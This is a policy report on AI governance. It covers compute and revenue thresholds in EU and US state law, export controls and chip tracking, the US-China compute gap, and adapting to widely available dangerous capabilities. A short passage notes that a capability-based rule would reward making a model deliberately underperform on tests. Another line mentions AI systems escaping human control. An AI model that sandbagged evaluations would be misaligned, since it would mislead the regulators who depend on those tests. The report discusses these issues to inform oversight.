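Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but lowered it to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a small specialised model might be dangerous in that field. The reporting rule for clusters applied only if links faster than 100 gigabits per second connected the chips. Caputo notes that the Secretary of Commerce was supposed to replace these initial figures with better ones.

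California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the figure of 10^26. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as following the same core template. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads them as covering any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

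All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run intended to pass that figure, so a regulator can have authority over the company before the model exists. Both states' definitions refer to the computing power the company itself uses, so a business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is probably not covered, although the wording is ambiguous.

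The laws then divide frontier developers by revenue. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents.

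The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* and California's law apply their main civil penalties only to large developers. A new company with billions of dollars from investors but no sales could train a frontier model, fail to report an incident and owe no penalty under these provisions.

| Rule | Training compute | Revenue test | Later training | Who can change the figure | Status in December 2026 |
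|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption | None | Counts improvements before release | European Commission | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26 | None | Not specified | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | $500 million for heavier duties | Counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
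| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California | Legislature, with yearly advice from 2029 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; many duties start in 2028 |

New York's law originally covered models that both exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Hochul signed that version in December 2025 and the amended one in March 2026. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with the revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

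The cost test would have become outdated as chips got cheaper. The example run cost $165 million at March 2026 rents. If rents then fell in line with hardware progress of 1.49-fold a year, the cost would drop below $100 million in about 15 months. The law would then no longer have covered a model trained with 10^26 operations, even though the model was no less capable.

Illinois goes further than the other two states in checking compliance. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law and its own controls, and must have access to unredacted documents. Developers must also file disclosure statements from January 2027.

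### How slowly the state thresholds can change

California's legislators considered a faster way to update their law. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation, but a later version only allowed the Department of Technology to advise the Legislature. The final law requires the department to give that advice every year, starting by January 2027.

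The department must recommend definitions that apply to models "at the frontier" and to well-resourced developers. It must also consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can check it. These are good criteria for a frontier rule, but they do not require the department to find the smallest model that could cause a catastrophe.

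New York's regulator can issue rules to implement the state's law and add reporting requirements, but the provision granting this power does not mention the threshold. The first official recommendations for changing each law are due in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. Between the Illinois law taking effect and the first recommendations there, frontier training compute would grow 25-fold at its recent rate, and the compute needed for a fixed capability would fall ninefold if it kept falling threefold a year. The legislature would then have to pass an amendment.

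An unchanged threshold will also cover more models each year. Crowell & Moring cite a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The revenue test may keep the number of large developers much lower, since one company can release many models.

### Thresholds in treaty proposals

Proposals for international agreements cover a much wider range, and some would ban large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set a limit, with one prohibiting training above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. Three of the four also set a lower level at which licensing or monitoring would begin, at 10^22 in the strictest and 10^25 in the other two.

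The example run would therefore be illegal under two proposals and need a licence under the other two. The strictest ban would require inspectors to find much smaller clusters, because a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, compared with 320,000 for a run of 10^27.

### Hooker's case against thresholds and the case for a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that thresholds in their current form are shortsighted and will probably fail to reduce risk. Hooker says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. According to Ansari, Hooker also holds that risk doesn't rise steadily with training compute and that much of a model's capability depends on how people use it. If governments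 keep thresholds, Hooker recommends that the thresholds adjust as models change and combine compute with other measures of risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They thought crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer scrutiny, such as testing, but should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer has to take.

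Both positions reject compute as a complete measure of risk, but they differ over how often a compute-based filter will miss a dangerous model. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than flagging a harmless one, because later tests can clear the harmless model, but a model the filter misses may never be examined.

Later models show this weakness. Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored Grok 4, but the EU's presumption would apply only to Grok 4. Kimi K3 is a harder case for the American states, because it came within months of the frontier but probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If so, it already falls below a threshold meant to cover frontier models.

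Compute still helps identify the leading developers, since Mertens and colleagues estimated that it accounted for most of the performance at the frontier. This supports Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a filter for new frontier models, provided the threshold is low enough to include close followers. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a fixed threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous capability, because a smaller model may reach the same capability within months.

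Developers can also avoid the filter deliberately. Ansari lists four methods identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using unusually large amounts of inference. The state laws count fine-tuning compute, but not the compute behind a teacher model whose answers a developer uses for distillation.

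### Measuring something other than training compute

Any measure that replaces training compute has to be relevant to the danger, and regulators have to be able to check it without relying entirely on the developer.

| Basis of the rule | What it measures | Who can verify it | How a developer could evade it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tasks a model can do | Testers with access to the model | Make the model underperform | Tests become too easy or miss new uses |
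| Revenue | Size of the business | Financial auditors | Postpone sales | Says less about danger as training gets cheaper |
| Research spending | Effort put into building models | Auditors with access to internal accounts | Record costs under another heading | The same budget buys more capability each year |
| Total compute, including inference | Scale of development and use | Cloud companies and chip owners | Divide work among providers | Rises with ordinary commercial use |
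| Perplexity | How well a model predicts text | Testers who can see the model's probabilities | Make the model predict test text badly | Differences shrink as models improve |

**Capability tests** are the most direct basis for a rule about a fixed danger. If a model trained with little compute can carry out a cyberattack as well as one trained with much more, a good test will detect that. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and a regulator can't thoroughly test every released model, so it still needs the first filter to choose which ones to examine.

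A rule based on tests would give developers, who usually want high benchmark scores, a reason to want low ones, so a regulator would need to supervise the testing or repeat it. Testers must also try as hard as a determined user would. A model that succeeds at a task 1 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The state laws leave much of this to the companies, which choose the capability thresholds in their own risk frameworks and explain how they assess them.

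**Entity-based regulation** applies to a company because of the company's characteristics rather than those of a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* and suggest spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Such a rule can cover everything a leading developer does, including experiments and models it uses only internally.

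Revenue is easier to check than research spending, but it can be a poor measure of a developer's technical ability. A company could spend $165 million renting the chips for the example run long before it earned $500 million. A threshold based on research spending would cover a well-funded newcomer earlier. It would also count spending on experiments, which a threshold for single training runs leaves out.

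Neither test would reliably cover a follower that reaches a dangerous capability cheaply. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's costs about $10 million, and many companies that aren't large by any measure could spend that much. Entity-based rules are therefore best suited to dangers that depend on a developer being ahead of everyone else, and they could supplement a capability rule but not replace it.

A threshold based on a developer's total compute would include work that a training threshold misses. Ansari found no duties on inference in the EU's rule, the revoked American order or the voluntary British approach. The state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, much of which goes to having the model generate attempts, but not the compute used later to run the model for paying users.

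If a rule counted all inference, a harmless chatbot could exceed almost any compute limit just by having enough customers. A better total would include training, experiments, data generation and AI agents doing research inside the company, but leave out ordinary customer use. Cloud companies would find it hard to tell how much of a customer's computing served each purpose. Ansari also found no method of overseeing inference that would be adequate against a state determined to evade it.

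### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

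Perplexity is another way to express the loss that developers reduce in pretraining:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 6 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not need to fall as algorithms improve, because a developer that reached the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute would be subject to the same limit.

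Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought developers could easily game the measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

That last objection is serious. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company close to a limit could stop pretraining and put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning, so its model would become more capable while its perplexity stayed the same or got worse. Regulators could measure the model before this later training, but nobody would intend to use that version.

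Small differences in perplexity can also represent large differences in effort. In the scaling law that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson used, raising effective compute from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP lowers perplexity only from about 6.0 to 5.9. The exact values depend on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would need a common test to compare results. Perplexity could be a useful check on pretraining progress alongside a compute threshold, but it is a poor choice as the only limit.

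### A procedure for revising thresholds

A government that wants to cover both the frontier and a fixed danger should use two thresholds and review them separately. The higher one can impose demanding duties because it applies to a few rich companies. The lower one will apply to many more, so its duties should be light at first, such as notifying the regulator and allowing a short test. The EU's thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 roughly fit this pattern, although the lower one identifies general-purpose models and is not tied to any particular danger.

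**The frontier threshold** needs review at least once a year because frontier training compute grows about fivefold in that time. A regulator could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI tentatively finds that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage, which gives some reason to choose that fraction. A tenth of Grok 4's training compute would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is half the threshold in the state laws, so it would be more likely to cover Kimi K3.

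A threshold based only on the largest training run would be unstable. For example, accepting the outside guess for GPT-4.5's training compute would raise the threshold eightfold. The typical size of the largest runs at several leading developers would be a steadier basis. Regulators should announce each change in advance and apply it only to runs that start later, so that companies know their duties before they begin training.

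**The capability threshold** should start from the cheapest model known to have the capability, with a margin for progress before the next change takes effect:

threshold = lowest known training compute ÷ a^t

Here *a* is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, and *t* is the number of years until the next revision takes effect. Suppose that the capability of concern first appeared in a model like Grok 4 and that Kimi K2.5, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, is the model that matched it with the least compute. With a year until the next revision, the threshold would be 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed falls threefold a year, or 5.8 × 10^23 if it falls tenfold. Runs of those sizes would cost about $3 million and $1 million at March 2026 rental prices. A real calculation would compare models on a test of the dangerous skill instead of a general index.

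A review every six months would suit this threshold better than a yearly one, because a tenfold fall per year is more than a threefold fall in six months. Most legislatures can't act that quickly, but they could let an agency change the figure within a fixed range, while still deciding themselves which dangers justify a rule and which duties developers should have.

Some events should lead to a review without waiting for the scheduled date:

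- *A model below the threshold has the capability.* One well-supported test result is enough to show that a capability threshold is too high. For a frontier threshold, the equivalent sign is an uncovered model that performs about as well as the leaders' newest ones.
- *Most covered models turn out to be harmless.* If companies keep winning exemptions or tests keep finding nothing, the regulator can raise the threshold and spend its time elsewhere. It should first check that the tests were demanding enough.
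- *Developers gather just below the line.* Several runs reported at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or several companies with revenue just under $500 million, would suggest that developers are arranging their work to avoid the rule.
- *Reported figures no longer fit outside evidence.* Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own compute figures. A regulator should compare these with cloud records and the model's size, and investigate large differences.

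Incident reports alone will not reveal the first of these failures, because California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents with models below the threshold. The regulator therefore has to test some models the rule does not cover itself, especially new open-weight ones, as Britain's AI Security Institute already does for cyber skills.

Lowering the capability threshold works only while the regulator can find the developers it covers. Once a training run costs $1 million and fits on a few hundred chips, many developers may never notify anyone, and lowering the threshold again will not bring them under supervision.

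## Keeping track of chips and of access to them

If a regulator can't rely on developers to come forward, it can look for their chips. To apply a compute-based rule, a government needs to know how many AI chips manufacturers make, who holds them and who rents time on them. Production limits how much training the world can do, holdings show where large training runs could take place, and rental records show who could carry them out.

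The count has to be very accurate. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Nvidia sells in 2026 will total 23 million H100-equivalents. If a government lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing 230,000 would be enough for seven example runs at once.

### Why new chips are easier to count than old ones

Nearly all leading AI chips pass through TSMC's factories and contain memory from one of three companies, and TSMC depends on ASML's lithography machines. A government with access to these few companies' records could estimate the supply of chips before anyone buys them. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of work on a wafer of high-bandwidth memory and a finished AI chip, so a government could use memory production to estimate chip supply months ahead. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that memory, packaging and processors need separate tracking because two chips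 that each count as one unit can use very different amounts of them.

In the United States, a January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), already requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. They can overcome the presumption in specified ways, for example if the government has approved the chip's designer. Companies that design powerful new chips therefore come under scrutiny before they have any of those chips to sell.

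After a sale, information about chips is scattered among resellers, cloud companies and customs offices in many countries. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* concludes that enforcers cannot effectively track AI chips at scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. In Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none of the missing chips reached China. Across all publicly alleged cases, diverted or missing chips total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling to China.

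Whole data centres are easier to track than single chips. Epoch AI traced the growth of Huawei's Horinger site from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August, partly by checking satellite images for finished cooling towers and spinning fans.

### American export controls before November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking on 7 October 2022. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a branch in another country. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls. In May 2026, it restated the headquarters rule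 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the most ambitious plan, the AI Diffusion Rule (*Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. It also covered the weights of some closed models. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

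Controls on sales to China then loosened. In January 2026, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for certain chips and began to judge applications case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register cap each product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. The Chinese buyer must also check its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

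### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could generally rent one in another country. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover cloud computing services, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November and narrows that exception considerably.

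BIS requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they are going to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS considers each application case by case.

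Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. For each chip, this measure multiplies the peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16), so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a single system.

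At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, roughly a fortieth of the example run. They could also run 19 copies of a model as large as Kimi K3. The rule thus lets a Chinese company rent enough chips for modest commercial use without a licence, but requires one long before the company could rent a cluster large enough for frontier training.

If a data centre begins to provide significant computing power to a covered company after its chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence. Owners and operators of data centres that were already doing so when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show to users, are exempt because BIS considers them less of a security threat.

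The duty to investigate customers may matter as much as the licences do for keeping track of compute. Data centres must now find out whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Governments previously had little access to such information about rented chips abroad.

The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. American companies operating there don't need these licences if the exporter reports the transactions. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. The rule also gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption about advanced chips when the designer is based in a country for which exporters need a licence.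 It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The details may still change, as comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a main subject of the comments, and calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. BIS used a procedure that puts a rule into force before the public can comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) says agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that the rule came out the week after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of his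 ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

### Registries, location checks and customer checks

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, its owner and every later sale, much as governments register cars. It would show how many chips each owner has, but not who rents them or what they compute. Most of the work is administrative. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, far fewer than the new cars Americans buy in a year. Registering chips already in use would take longer, because their owners would have to declare them. Ansari cites an international proposal by Ramiah and colleagues that includes chip registries.

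A location check tests whether a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Replies to several servers can often narrow the chip's location to a region, but not to a building. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips already have keys for proving their identity, so a basic version of this check would mainly need software and a network of servers. A government would first have to find out how often ordinary network delays make a chip look too far away when its location has been declared honestly.

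Of these tools, only customer checks identify who is renting computing power. A cloud company would verify a customer's owners, senior staff and stated purpose. Ansari rates this as possible in the near term and notes that Executive Order 14110 had already directed American providers to identify foreign customers. Combining reports from many providers is harder.

Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the example run used its 70 million H100-hours over 90 days, a warning at half that total would reach a regulator 45 days before the run finished. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs some form of customer checks even to enforce its existing policies.

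Providers could learn more from records they already keep for billing. In cooperative settings, software using data on power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Electricity use alone is much less reliable, because climate simulations also draw steady power. Ansari found no published figure for how often such monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

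| Tool | What it reveals | Readiness | Cost to privacy and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | Mostly administrative for new chips | Exposes companies' capacity to officials and perhaps to competitors; slows resale |
| Location check | The rough area a chip is in | Needs software, servers and large trials | Foreign buyers may distrust chips that report to another country |
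| Customer checks | Who rents large amounts of compute | Near-term | Providers hold more personal and ownership data; foreign customers may choose other suppliers |
| Billing and usage records | How much compute a customer uses, and probably whether it is training a model | Already usable with cooperative providers | Can reveal business plans, even without access to data |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | Requires trust in the maker's hardware; may slow or complicate chips |

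The readiness ratings for the last three tools are Ansari's. Built-in meters would give the most direct check on a training-compute threshold, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, for a total of five and a half to eight years. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, a group with $1 million could match the example run in 3.4 years. Customer checks and registries are therefore much more useful to a government that wants to act before then.

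### The objection that controls create a rival

All these tools work best while the chip industry is concentrated in a few cooperative countries. Critics of export controls argue that the controls themselves end this concentration. They say a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei instead, and the revenue helps Huawei build a supply chain that the US government can't monitor or shut off.

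The first part of this argument has already come true. Huawei and Cambricon, two Chinese chip designers, are set to dominate the country's market for AI servers, according to Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026). Huawei's head, Eric Xu, says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

But Huawei can't yet make enough chips to meet demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so the 2026 total is equivalent to only 880,000 H100s. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, and that the company admits supply falls short of demand.

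Memory is the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and about 510,000 rely on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. They built the stockpile before the December 2024 controls, and it will probably run out in 2026. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also lacks ASML's most advanced machines and fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC.

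The objection thus applies much better to controls on finished chips, which increase demand for Huawei's products, than to controls on memory and machines, which limit how many Huawei can make. In the longer run, guaranteed demand could still pay for Chinese memory factories and lithography machines, and Epoch AI expects memory production to grow quickly through 2030.

Removing the controls might not stop this investment either. In July 2025, the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the controls, but China restricted imports of it. The Chinese government evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American chips. The controls may also cause American companies to lose sales to suppliers in allied countries with weaker rules, as the American Action Forum notes.

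### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese chips are better established for running models than for training them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, which makes it harder to keep thousands of chips busy. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

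However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If each chip was as fast as the average Ascend made in 2026, the cluster had the peak speed of about 29,000 H100s, close to the 32,000 in the example run, but it would probably have used less of that speed in practice.

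### Whether the gap is still widening

Chip for chip, China is falling further behind. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the difference to reach about 17.5-fold in 2027. David Feith, in a text published by the Hudson Institute, gives export controls much of the credit, though some of the widening comes from Nvidia's own progress. The gap in computing per dollar is smaller. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, a B300 offers 3.4 times as much as an Ascend 950.

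Chip exports to China could quickly narrow the gap in total compute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so these exports would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output.

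Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, compares two American policies. In one, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In the other, the government strictly enforces controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws licences for H200 exports. Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent:

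| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Strict enforcement gives the larger gap in every column. The critics argue, however, that enforcement makes fast Chinese growth more likely. If it were the only cause of fast growth, the fair comparison would be between strict enforcement with fast growth and renting with slow growth, and both lead to a fivefold gap in 2030. Enforcement would then have increased the advantage for only a few years. Those years could be decisive if AI systems soon learn to build their own successors, which is why some supporters of strict controls want them now. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies.

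A gap in total compute is a poor measure of absolute capability. Huawei's 2026 output could in principle support 27 example runs at once. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but it is enough for at least 375 example runs.

Renting chips also leaves a record with an American company, whereas the only records of chips made and used in China are in China. China's supply chain is also highly concentrated, since Huawei relies on SMIC for processors and mainly on one company, CXMT, for domestic high-bandwidth memory. The Chinese government could therefore count Chinese-made chips about as easily as the American government can count Nvidia's. If Chinese production grows, overseeing every large training run will require both governments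 to share information.

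## Deciding what to do before the barrier falls

Even if the American and Chinese governments shared complete records of their chips, better algorithms would keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Eventually, governments will no longer be able to tell who can build one by counting large clusters. They have four main ways to prepare: use the remaining time to build defences, keep the ability to halt AI development, help society withstand misuse of widely available models, or limit the power of the few companies at the frontier. A government can combine parts of these strategies, but they rest on different assumptions about how long the barrier will last and what will happen when it falls.

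### Building defences in the critical period

This strategy assumes that the leading developers reach a dangerous capability first, that they notice it, and that defenders can do something useful before others reach it. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to make leading developers test their models for such capabilities and share the results. Defenders could then use the leaders' models to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Governments could also restrict things an attacker needs besides a model, such as laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA.

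Most AI policy tries to change what models can do or who can use them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls for more work on adaptation, which reduces the harm a capability causes once it has spread. The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the available time an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, which may be before any model has it. Governments can therefore lengthen it by forecasting better as well as by delaying the capability's spread. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, a group with $1 million could match the capability of the example run 3.4 years after a leader reached it. If defenders forecast that capability a year before the leader reached it, they would have 4.4 years to prepare.

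Toner accepts short delays but rejects the goal of permanently keeping a capability from spreading. She compares that goal to controlling uranium in a world where the amount needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could watch large stocks at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The defences are expensive. Toner's examples include training for the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and vaccines that work against many pathogens. Companies may not develop such defences unless governments pay them to. Some defences would also be intrusive. Pilz and colleagues note that an AI system protecting a network might need permission to act without human approval, and that protecting people from AI manipulation might mean monitoring their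 private messages.

The buffer may also be too short. Toner concedes that several threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make already-public models much better at hacking. Some dangerous models may be cheap to train from the start. Pilz and colleagues report that an early version of AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, which would cost about $165 at March 2026 compute rental prices. If a specialised biological model of that size were dangerous, the critical period would last only until someone else worked out how to build it.

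Toner replies that this strategy can fail and still be better than trying to stop the spread indefinitely, because that effort would become more invasive and less effective every year. She limits this argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much defenders can do with a few months' head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld the model from the public because of its hacking ability. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the company said the model could find tens of thousands of software flaws and write code to exploit them. Opus 4.6, its previous public model, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software.

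Anthropic called this a watershed for security and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model to search their own software for flaws. About 50 organisations took part at first, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Logan Graham of Anthropic said partners sometimes found twice as many serious flaws in a few weeks as they normally would in a year (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

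UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model was a real advance, finding a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. But Anthropic's lead may have been small, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes two studies in which small open models reproduced most of Anthropic's published flaw analyses. Those studies are weaker evidence of a small lead, because analysing an already public flaw is easier than finding a new one in a large program.

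On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, a modest improvement, and also restricted access to it. At the same time, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The public therefore waited two months for a model of this class, and attackers who wanted one without safeguards had to wait longer.

Open-weight models had not caught up by July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a British and American assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The assessment, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), used a benchmark that gives a model a known flaw and tests whether it can build a complete attack.

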